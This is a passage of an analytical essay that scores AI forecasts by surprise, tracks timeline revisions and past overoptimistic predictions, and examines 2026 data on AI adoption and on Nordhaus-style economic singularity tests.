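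In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* (clearthis and Caracoa), 73 people on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of this happening before July 2025 at 1%. It didn't happen, which amounts to 0.01 bits of surprise. Another Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), set a stricter test, requiring AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 but put 26.5% on a date before 2030. They would be much less surprised by a solution before 2030 than the researchers would, though 17 people is a very small sample.

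The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, is harder to score because most forecasts were about AI solving any one of these problems, and Navier–Stokes had already settled those. Still, anyone who gave 10% to AI solving at least one of them by 2027 can't consistently have given more than 10% to the Riemann hypothesis alone. The proof therefore carried at least 3.3 bits of surprise by the standards of 2025, but probably far fewer by those of October 2026, because forecasters had just watched AI solve a comparable problem and hundreds of lesser ones. Adding both results at their 2025 values would count the same mistake about AI's mathematical ability twice.

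### Forecasts for 2026

The expert panel forecast AI timelines again from April 20 to May 11, 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the group, which has 339 experts alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, a change in the median is more likely to come from people changing their minds than from different people taking part.

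The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. It also reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos on May 8, before the survey closed. The experts' forecast matches a doubling time of seven months, which was already out of date. METR had measured a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, which would have put the forecast at 5.8 hours.

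The experts' view of AI's effect on society changed much less. The panel used a scale that places a technology of the century, such as electricity, at level 8, a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the level experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. They gave level 8 a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance, and level 10 an 11% chance.

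The panel also considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the work in every desk-based occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% chance gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

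Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows that judging a prediction early can mislead. On January 14, Cotra predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. After METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours in February, Cotra abandoned the forecast in a post on Planned Obsolescence and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

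In November METR put the best public models at about 27 hours. A smooth curve through Cotra's January figures gives roughly a 40% chance of that or more, or 1.3 bits of surprise. So the original forecast was very good, and the correction looks too high by a factor of nearly four. METR used newer and harder tasks in November, and the year isn't quite over, but 27 hours would have to double almost twice to reach 100 hours. Cotra had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, it will add 0.15 bits to the total surprise.

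### When forecasters change their minds

Forecasts about the distant future can't be scored yet, so people often treat revisions as evidence instead. The largest wave of revisions came in November 2026. On November 10, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published an update. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of its arriving before 2029. In the update, they also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports.

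On November 13 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year Patel would have said superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, was at least most of a decade away. Largely because of AI's progress in mathematics, Patel now expects it to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

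Ege Erdil, who cofounded the AI company Mechanize, has moved much less. In a debate on Patel's podcast on November 27, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. People with short and long timelines can agree almost completely about next year's benchmark scores. Epoch AI points out that someone may have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work, and cites Erdil's disagreement with Eli Lifland, a coauthor of *AI 2027*, as an example. A high score can't settle that disagreement because it wouldn't surprise either of them.

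Consistent forecasters shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. If they expect to shorten their timeline next month, they already have a reason to shorten it now. The AI Futures Project revised its timelines three times in 2026, and each time they got shorter. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August revision, in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was small, and November's was the largest. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time, so the pattern is only weak evidence that the group had been too slow to update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi makes the stronger accusation that many people are correcting for months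 of ignoring evidence. Zvi still puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

A forecast can also be far off even if the trends behind it hold. In 2020, Cotra used comparisons such as the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, and then estimated how fast the available power was growing. Together, these estimates put AGI in the 2050s. By 2022, Cotra had moved the date to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of the premises were correct but the date was about 20 years too late. Since AGI hasn't arrived, the claim about the date relies on today's forecasts, which may also be wrong.

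### Predictions that came too early

AI also has a long history of overly optimistic predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

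In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists, partly because reading scans is only some of their work. That same year John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years, but in 2021 people were still driving nearly all of them.

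None of these forecasts came with a probability. If Simon had been 90% sure of each prediction, each failure would have been worth 3.3 bits of surprise, the same as the Millennium result was for the expert panel. If that panel's miss counts as evidence for a revolution, Simon's misses should count as evidence against earlier claims of one.

Famous failed forecasts are no more representative than famous successful ones. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September 4, five of its 11 predictions had been graded, and only the one that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The failures were Hinton's prediction and three predictions for 2025, which were that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human, and that agents would join the workforce. Bold claims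 by famous people attract attention, so this collection was likely to include many that were too optimistic.

It also treats a prediction that comes true a few months late the same as one that misses by 30 years. Todd found that AI company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, and that someone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. Simon's deadlines would have had to be four times as long to be right about chess alone.

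### Surprise without a break, and a break without surprise

A large surprise and a trend break can occur separately, as these four cases show.

| | Trend break | No new trend break |
|---|---|---|
| **Large surprise** | Olympiad gold in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it 2.3% in 2022, before reasoning models made progress steeper. | The 80% time horizon in May 2026. It came close to the experts' forecast for December within weeks, while Epoch AI's public index stayed on its line from 2024. |
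| **Little surprise** | FrontierMath in 2025. AI Digest's readers expected 40% and the result was 40.7%, at the faster pace that began in 2024. | The American economy up to October 2026. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment, and Todd found none. |

The time horizon in May 2026 is the least certain case, since the index and the horizon are different measures and a single model can be ahead of its trend. But the experts' forecasts would have been too low even if progress had only continued at its recent rate. Steady exponential progress will keep surprising people as long as they base their forecasts on an older, slower trend.

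On FrontierMath, by contrast, an acceleration that was large by the standards of 2023 hardly surprised AI Digest's readers, because they had seen the first reasoning models and expected rapid improvement. Anyone who relied on expert surprise to detect an acceleration would have missed this one.

### Whose expectations, and how many

The result of the test can depend on which forecasters are chosen. When asked for the year in which AI will complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the panel's superforecasters gave a median of 2028, its experts 2030, and the public 2037. If AI reaches that level in 2027, these forecasts will have been one, three and ten years too late, and a reporter could choose the most newsworthy error. An analyst should name the group before seeing the outcome, and preferably report more than one.

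Overconfident forecasts make events look more surprising than they are. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon make major advances in mathematics, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". If Marcus meant a probability of 0.1%, such advances would carry about 10 bits of surprise, and if he meant zero, the surprise would be infinite. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) asked readers 30 questions about AI and had them give ranges they were 90% sure contained the answers. Before any answer was known, Carlini concluded from the ranges that people were probably overconfident. Taking the median of a large group's forecasts reduces the effect of a few extreme ones, but not of an error that most people share.

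A question's wording can also make the recorded forecast differ from what people believe. The panel forecasts whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the result mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about other panelists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a similar objection to another of the panel's questions. The organizers had treated answers about how panelists would judge AI progress as probabilities of that progress. They changed the wording but maintained that the main findings held.

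Expectations also adapt. By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both of the errors described above, and the later forecasts were more accurate. If everyone does this, surprise will fall toward its normal level even if AI keeps improving at the same extraordinary speed, and that drop could look like a slowdown. Keeping old forecasts helps to avoid this confusion. Scoring 2026 results against forecasts from 2022 shows how far AI has moved beyond what people then thought likely, while scoring them against forecasts from late 2025 shows whether it did anything new.

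Finally, forecasters' predictions may not be independent. Participants in the 2022 tournament tried to persuade one another, because the organizers wanted to see whether they could. Metaculus displays the community's forecast next to where new forecasters enter their own. Cotra had heard from other forecasters that a 10% chance of automated AI research seemed high. AI forecasters can also copy predictions. *The Copier Line* describes a model whose predictions had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, which suggests it was mostly repeating them.

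If the errors of $n$ forecasters have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, and each is equally accurate, their average is only as reliable as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.3, AI Digest's 421 readers would be worth about three. Nobody has measured the correlation for this group, but even a modest one makes the size of a survey much less impressive. Forecasters who write down their estimates before any discussion should have less correlated errors, though they will still have read many of the same articles.

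Several groups shortened their timelines in November 2026, largely in response to a single measurement. The AI Futures Project's main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, and Zvi writes that many other people were reacting to METR's report on Anthropic. An analyst who has already counted METR's finding as evidence of acceleration shouldn't count these revisions as further evidence for it.

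## Checking how widely and deeply AI is used

A better model changes a field only if people there use it. Many people who call AI a revolution point out that it has already spread to a wide range of fields. An analyst can check how many fields use AI, how often people use it, what share of their work it assists, and whether they have reorganized that work around it.

The share of people who use AI can differ widely from the share of working hours in which they use it. If all ten employees in an office work 40 hours a week and use AI for one of them, the adoption rate is 100%, but AI assists only 2.5% of working hours. If instead one employee uses AI for all 40 hours and the others never use it, both figures are 10%.

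### What makes a technology general-purpose

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea of a general-purpose technology. Bresnahan later defined it as a technology that many industries use, that can keep improving, and that enables innovation in the fields that use it. Electricity fits this definition. At first it mainly powered street lights and street railways. Later, engineers improved power generation, inventors developed washing machines and refrigerators, and manufacturers reorganized their factories.

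Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) explain in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* that new applications of a general purpose technology encourage improvements in the technology itself, which make more applications possible. This loop can raise productivity repeatedly, while most inventions raise it once.

AI clearly keeps improving. The other two marks are harder to establish, and researchers have looked for them in patents, job advertisements and lists of work tasks.

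Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, studied American patents from 1990 to 2019. To measure how widely inventors used AI, they looked at the technical fields of later patents that cited AI patents. If $s_j$ is the share of citations that come from field $j$, then

$$\text{generality} = 1-\sum_j s_j^2$$

The measure of how evenly citations are spread across fields is 0 if they all come from one field and 0.875 if they come equally from eight. The researchers also measured growth in AI patents and the variety of technical categories the patents covered.

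There is no settled way to decide which patents involve AI, so researchers tried four methods. A keyword search found about 67,000 patents, while the US patent office's machine learning method found about 595,000. All four methods agreed on only 1.36% of the patents. The patents found by each method showed all three marks of a general-purpose technology, though to different extents. But the recent trend depended on the method, with AI patenting speeding up according to two and slowing according to the other two.

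### A test with 202 million job advertisements

Patents show what people invent, not what they use, and the patent office takes about three years to grant one. Goldfarb and colleagues looked for earlier evidence in 202 million American online job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019. They studied the 21 technologies that appeared both as job skills in the advertisements and on the "hype cycle" lists of Gartner, a research firm that tracks how expectations of new technologies rise and fall.

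To measure wide use, they calculated how evenly the job advertisements mentioning each technology were spread across industries. They used the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 if all industries have equal amounts and 1 if a single industry has everything. They repeated the calculation for research jobs alone, as a sign of whether people in many industries were innovating with the technology. To judge whether the technology could keep improving, they used the number of research jobs that mentioned it and their share of all jobs that mentioned it.

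Machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, often appeared in the same advertisements as five related skills, such as data science. Machine learning represents this whole group in the ranking, which leaves 16 technologies. The table shows six of the 16 in 2019.

| Technology | Gini, all jobs | Research jobs | Research share | Gini, research jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 (5th) | 19,772 (1st) | 13.0% (4th) | 0.60 (1st) |
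| Cloud computing | 0.62 (3rd) | 11,274 (2nd) | 1.9% (13th) | 0.63 (2nd) |
| Robotics | 0.57 (2nd) | 6,405 (3rd) | 6.1% (7th) | 0.64 (3rd) |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 (1st) | 6,354 (4th) | 1.6% (14th) | 0.74 (5th) |
| 3D printing | 0.75 (7th) | 1,569 (8th) | 12.5% (5th) | 0.82 (6th) |
| Blockchain | 0.77 (9th) | 524 (11th) | 3.3% (11th) | 0.89 (9th) |

Only machine learning was in the top five on every measure. Telecommunications is a useful comparison because other researchers had already classed it as a general-purpose technology, although it was more mature than machine learning.

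Goldfarb and colleagues compared their measures with patents and found that technologies with jobs in more industries had more patents. The job measures also helped predict the number of patents five years later, even after allowing for earlier patents. The research share was less convincing, since technologies with a higher share had fewer patents. A high share may only mean that a technology hasn't left the laboratory. The gene-editing method CRISPR had the highest share, with 71% of its jobs in research, but ranked next to last for wide use.

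The same test would have missed machine learning in 2010, when only 7,255 advertisements mentioned it and its Gini coefficient for all jobs was 0.78. Quantum computing could have been in a similar position in 2019, so a low rank may only mean it's too early to tell. A high rank isn't proof either, because nobody has established a score at which a technology becomes general-purpose. The study shows that machine learning was a stronger candidate than 3D printing or blockchain, which people had also called general-purpose. It doesn't measure how much employees used any of them, because job advertisements record only what employers want.

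Those data end three years before ChatGPT. Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, appears to have all three marks, according to *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, a working paper from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) provides some evidence of further innovation. It found that AI led programmers to experiment more with new libraries (packages of ready-made code) and to combine libraries in ways nobody had tried before.

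### From trying AI to relying on it

The most detailed American figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks roughly 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 about their work each quarter. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses the survey to measure how many people use generative AI. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, gives the share of working hours that generative AI assists. Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026) reports on a Gallup poll that asked 23,717 employees about daily AI use.

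| Measure of use in the United States | Share | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 62% | May 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who use it for their job | 45% | May 2026 | Bick and colleagues |
| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39.2% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |
| Employees who use AI at work every day | 13% | February 2026 | Tech Newsday |
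| Working hours that generative AI assists | 6.3% | Second quarter of 2026 | FRED Blog |

Most American adults use AI, but it plays no part in about 94% of working hours, and a writer could truthfully report either fact alone. If weekly users work as many hours as everyone else, they use AI for about 16% of their working time, or a little over six hours of a 40-hour week.

Most of the recent growth has come from new users. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers using AI each week grew by 39%. The share of work hours assisted by AI grew by 54% over roughly the same period, from 4.1% to 6.3%, so assisted hours per user rose by only about 11%. Daily use has also grown slowly. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports that the share of working-age adults using generative AI at work every day rose from 12.1% to 12.6%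 in the year to August 2025.

Surveys of businesses give lower figures. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. According to TechInformed, the share for the second quarter was just over 21%. Six months earlier, just over 20% of firms had expected to be using AI by then, so the surprise test shows little surprise over this half-year.

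Percentages of firms count a two-person shop as much as a large corporation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms employed 32% of workers. But in a survey of about 6,000 executives at roughly the same time, 78% of firms in the United States used some form of AI, as did 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia, according to the Japanese technology site @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week, and 28% didn't use it at all.

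Changing the wording of a question can also produce a false trend break. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services". The new question covers "any of its business functions", as the Federal Reserve (2026) notes, so a firm that uses AI only in its accounts department can now answer yes. Shortly before the change, Mint reported that 11% of workers were at firms using AI. The new question produced a figure of 32% at most a few months later, but the difference does not show that AI use tripled.

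### Widespread but shallow

To find out which work AI assists, Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation. Workers marked the tasks they performed and then the ones for which they regularly used AI.

More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about one in six had rates above 70%. Rates ranged from 87% among computer and information research scientists to 5% among animal caretakers. The highest rate for any single task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information. Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". People with the same job and the same tasks often differ in whether they use AI at all.

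It also shows why predictions shouldn't replace data on use. Researchers often estimate an occupation's "exposure" to AI, for example by judging whether a language model could double a worker's productivity on each task. Depending on the method, exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption across occupations. Office and administrative jobs tend to score high, but only 7.6% of receptionists and information clerks used AI. Bick and colleagues suggest that limited technical skills and rules about private data may hold these workers back.

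AI use could still deepen as people learn. Experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and using it in one part of life seems to encourage using it elsewhere. That would make sense if AI takes effort to learn but little effort to apply again. But among people who use AI at work, average weekly hours of use have stayed flat since late 2024. New users probably start with light use, which may lower the average and obscure growth among experienced users.

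### ChatGPT, the personal computer and the internet

Generative AI spread faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). By August 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 39% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer had reached about 20% three years after IBM launched its model in 1981. In a later version of the paper, Bick and colleagues looked at use at work separately and found that it had spread only about as fast as the personal computer.

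This comparison is unfair because the IBM machine cost more than $1,500 and had to be delivered, while ChatGPT was free and ran in a web browser on computers and phones people already owned. ChatGPT spread quickly partly because the two older technologies were already widespread.

The starting dates are also debatable. Apple sold a popular personal computer in 1977, and counting from then would make computer adoption look slower. OpenAI gave developers access to an earlier language model in 2020, and counting from then would make generative AI adoption look slower.

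"Use" also covers different levels of commitment. Buying a computer was a significant commitment, while someone who asks a chatbot a question every few weeks may count as an AI user. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week, but only a quarter use it every day. Since 62% of adults use it, about 15% of adults are daily users. The fast uptake is good evidence that AI is easy to try, but little evidence of how much AI will change things.

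### How much of a job AI can do

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents could take over whole pieces of paid work. It gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often people judge the result to be at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

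That is a very large gain in 13 months, but the index measures what AI can do, not how much people use it. It also covers only work that a freelancer can do remotely from a written brief. At a success rate of 41.3%, clients still need someone who can tell good results from bad ones.

Some programmers are already handing large projects to AI. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, from July 2026, Jarred Sumner describes moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months. One engineer, who did most of the work with a team's support, estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the job would once have taken a whole team a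 year or two.

These rewrites are examples of deep use, because a company that can rewrite its software in weeks can make different plans. But they are favorable cases, because the engineers were experts in AI tools and could compare the new version with a working program. Engineers are also more likely to publicize a successful rewrite than an abandoned one.

Medicine is moving more cautiously. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in Utah in which its AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* in Becker's Hospital Review, the AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The schedule depends on how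 quickly the company and the state build a safety record, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily shorten it.

Most small businesses that use AI have not reorganized around it. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training program for small-business owners. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. These graduates are hardly typical, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either one. But they are using AI for more serious work, with the share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and planning rising from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports on a separate survey of workers at small businesses, in which only 6% of those who used AI were automating workflows with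 minimal human involvement.

### The case for ordinary diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this is how new technologies usually spread. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, innovation turns them into useful products, and diffusion brings the products into regular use. Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, gives the example of a new language model (invention), a legal research tool that uses it (innovation), and many law firms adopting the tool (diffusion). Narayanan's slides based on the essay also separate early adoption from the later stage in which people adapt to the technology.

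A company can release a new model every few months, but a law firm has to check the product, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. A newer model doesn't make those steps much faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying they draw on past technological revolutions, in which adoption was slow and uncertain. When they call AI "normal", they don't mean it is unimportant. Hötte and colleagues note delays of up to 42 years before technologies such as electricity came into wider use.

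Radiology fits their account. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Prospect reports that the clinic employs 55% more radiologists than it did when Geoffrey Hinton advised people to stop training them.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, makes a different argument for continuity in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*. It traces AI's ideas to the 1930s and 1940s and attributes the recent success to more data, faster processors and cheap cloud computing rather than to any fundamental breakthrough. ITIF also doubts that AI will match the effect of electricity, which made lighting, refrigeration, broadcasting and computers possible, and argues that nearly every complex field still needs human oversight.

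A long history of ideas doesn't rule out a revolution, and this account of the causes understates the contribution of better methods. The need for oversight can also change. In Utah, it decreases on a published schedule. The comparison with electricity is harder to rebut, because AI assists 6.3% of working hours and the data on its use don't yet show an effect close to the one electricity had on homes and factories.

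Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits the adoption data better, but its weak point is the assumption that people do the work of adoption at roughly the speed they always have. AI can now do some of that work, including rewriting the old software that often keeps organizations from changing. If rewrites like GitHub's become routine, diffusion could speed up along with invention. Adoption could also matter before it is widespread. The people who build AI are among its heaviest users, and if it helps them build better models, a change in their small industry can affect all the others.

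The 2026 data on ability favor the critics of the "normal" view, while most of the data on use favor Narayanan and Kapoor, with the main exceptions in particular occupations. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) shows that 71.9% of managers used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026, up from 49.6% a year earlier. Managers decide how other people work, so their adoption could lead to reorganization later. For scientists, FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026) shows the share of work hours assisted by generative AI rising from 3.9% to 10.1% over the same year. But the figure was 12.7% one quarter earlier, and swings that large suggest a small sample.

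The share of all working hours spent using AI is the best single number to watch, because it combines how many people use AI with how much they use it. At its growth rate since 2024, the share doubles about every two and a half to three years and would reach about 8% by the spring of 2027. A figure near 12% by then would mean the share had almost doubled in a year. That would be strong evidence that adoption had broken from its earlier trend, provided the survey's questions hadn't changed.

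## Looking for a revolution in economic data

A change on the scale of the industrial revolution would eventually alter how much people produce, what they earn and how fast the economy grows. Governments have measured all three for decades, using methods not designed with AI in mind. The economist William Nordhaus used such figures in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) to test for the most extreme outcome, a "singularity" in which computers push economic growth to ever higher rates.

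### How growth could feed on itself

Cheaper computing doesn't necessarily make a whole economy grow faster. In a draft of the same paper, Nordhaus (2017) points out that people can't eat electronic output, and that production also needs labor, energy and materials. If firms can't replace these inputs with computing, the inputs limit growth, and better computers eventually stop speeding it up.

An improving input takes a growing share of income only when the elasticity of substitution is above one. This elasticity measures how readily firms replace one input with another when prices change. If computing becomes 10% cheaper relative to labor and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use about 12.5% more computing per worker and spend more on it relative to wages. If the elasticity is 0.8, they use only about 8% more and spend less on it relative to wages.

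In Nordhaus's simplest model, output $Y$ comes from labor $L$ and information capital $K$, meaning computers and software, whose quality $A$ keeps improving. If $g$ stands for a growth rate and $\alpha$ for the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, then

$$g_Y=\alpha(g_A+g_K)+(1-\alpha)g_L$$

With an elasticity of $\sigma$, the ratio of capital's share to labor's share follows the amount of effective capital per worker:

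$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\propto\left(\frac{AK}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

If $\sigma$ is 1.25, the exponent is 0.2, and doubling effective capital per worker raises a capital share of 40% to about 43%. Reaching 80% takes about 13 doublings. As the share rises, growth depends less on slow-growing labor and more on fast-improving capital. Part of the extra output becomes new capital, which produces more output, so the growth rate keeps rising.

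Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labor, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. By year 80 wages were rising 200% a year, although workers received a vanishing share of total income. A falling labor share therefore doesn't have to make workers poorer. Autor and Kausik (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *Resolving the automation paradox*. In their model, further automation lowers labor's share but raises wages if the share is above a threshold that depends on capital per worker.

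Consumers could also speed up growth by shifting their spending toward goods that are rapidly getting cheaper. Nordhaus examined 89 categories of American spending since 1929 and found that those with the fastest price declines slightly lost share of total spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### Six tests and a date around 2100

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists the six tests in the published paper. The table pairs them with Nordhaus's results for the United States from the 2017 draft.

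| What should happen as a singularity approaches | Result |
|---|---|
| Firms can easily substitute capital for labor (elasticity above one) | Ambiguous: estimates are close to one |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital grows faster than output, at an increasing pace | No: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
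| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Official statistics miss more and more productivity growth | No sign of it |

The first test is the most important one for the model, but its result is the least clear. Nordhaus estimated the elasticity for 1948 to 2014 at 1.08 under one assumption about technology and 0.66 under another. Growth would eventually explode in the first case and stagnate in the second.

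The last test is indirect. If statisticians had badly underestimated how much computers were improving, productivity in the industries that buy computers would have appeared to rise without explanation. An airline, for example, would have produced far more than the figures for its equipment could explain. Nordhaus found exceptional growth from 1987 to 2014 in only one industry, the one that makes computers and electronics.

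For the two tests with positive results, Nordhaus projected how long a singularity would take. In the simulation, economic growth passed 20% a year when capital's share of income reached about 80%. Since 2000, that share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year in American business outside farming. Nordhaus's projection implies a share of about 40% in 2015. At that rate, the share would take 85 years to reach 80%, in 2100. The choice of sample could move the date by 20 years either way.

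The same calculation works with current data. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that labor's share of output had fallen to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves 47% for capital. Capital's share has therefore risen about 7 points in 11 years, or 0.64 points a year. At this faster rate, it would reach 80% around 2078, still half a century away. This date is very rough because statisticians have revised the data since Nordhaus used them.

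However, a straight line is an odd way to forecast a process that is supposed to accelerate. In the model, the 13 doublings take about 94 years if capital improves by 10% a year and its quantity stays the same, but only 13 years if effective capital doubles every year. AI improves faster than that on some measures, but it is still a small part of the economy's capital, which is mostly things like buildings and vehicles. The date depends on how quickly AI can take over the work that people and other capital do, which a line through past income shares can't show.

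### What the 2026 figures show

Productivity, measured here as output per hour of work, rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Tribune gives an average of 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. That is a real improvement, but it began three years before ChatGPT. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) reports growth of 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, so productivity growth was slowing while AI models were improving at record speed.

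AI's direct contribution may be too small to see in productivity data. The share of American working hours assisted by generative AI has risen by only 2.2 percentage points since late 2024. If AI made each of those extra hours a quarter more productive, it would have added about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Ordinary revisions are nearly as large. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of average annual productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%, mainly because people had worked fewer hours than it previously thought.

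The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter and the fastest in three years. An annual rate shows how much the economy would grow if the quarter's growth continued for a year. The actual increase over the quarter was 1.1%. A year earlier, CBS News' *U.S. GDP grew at a blistering 4.3% pace in the third quarter* (2025) had reported the same rate for the third quarter of 2025, but growth did not continue at that rate.

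Part of the 2026 growth figure also came from a change in measurement. The first estimate was 3.4%. According to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026), the government then raised its figures for investment and consumer spending, and the investment revision came mainly from new estimates of software prices. If software has become cheaper than statisticians thought, the same spending buys more of it, and measured growth rises. The productivity figures came out on November 5, before this revision, so they will probably rise too. If hours stay the same, the revision would add roughly 0.2 or 0.3 points to the 2.1% productivity figure.

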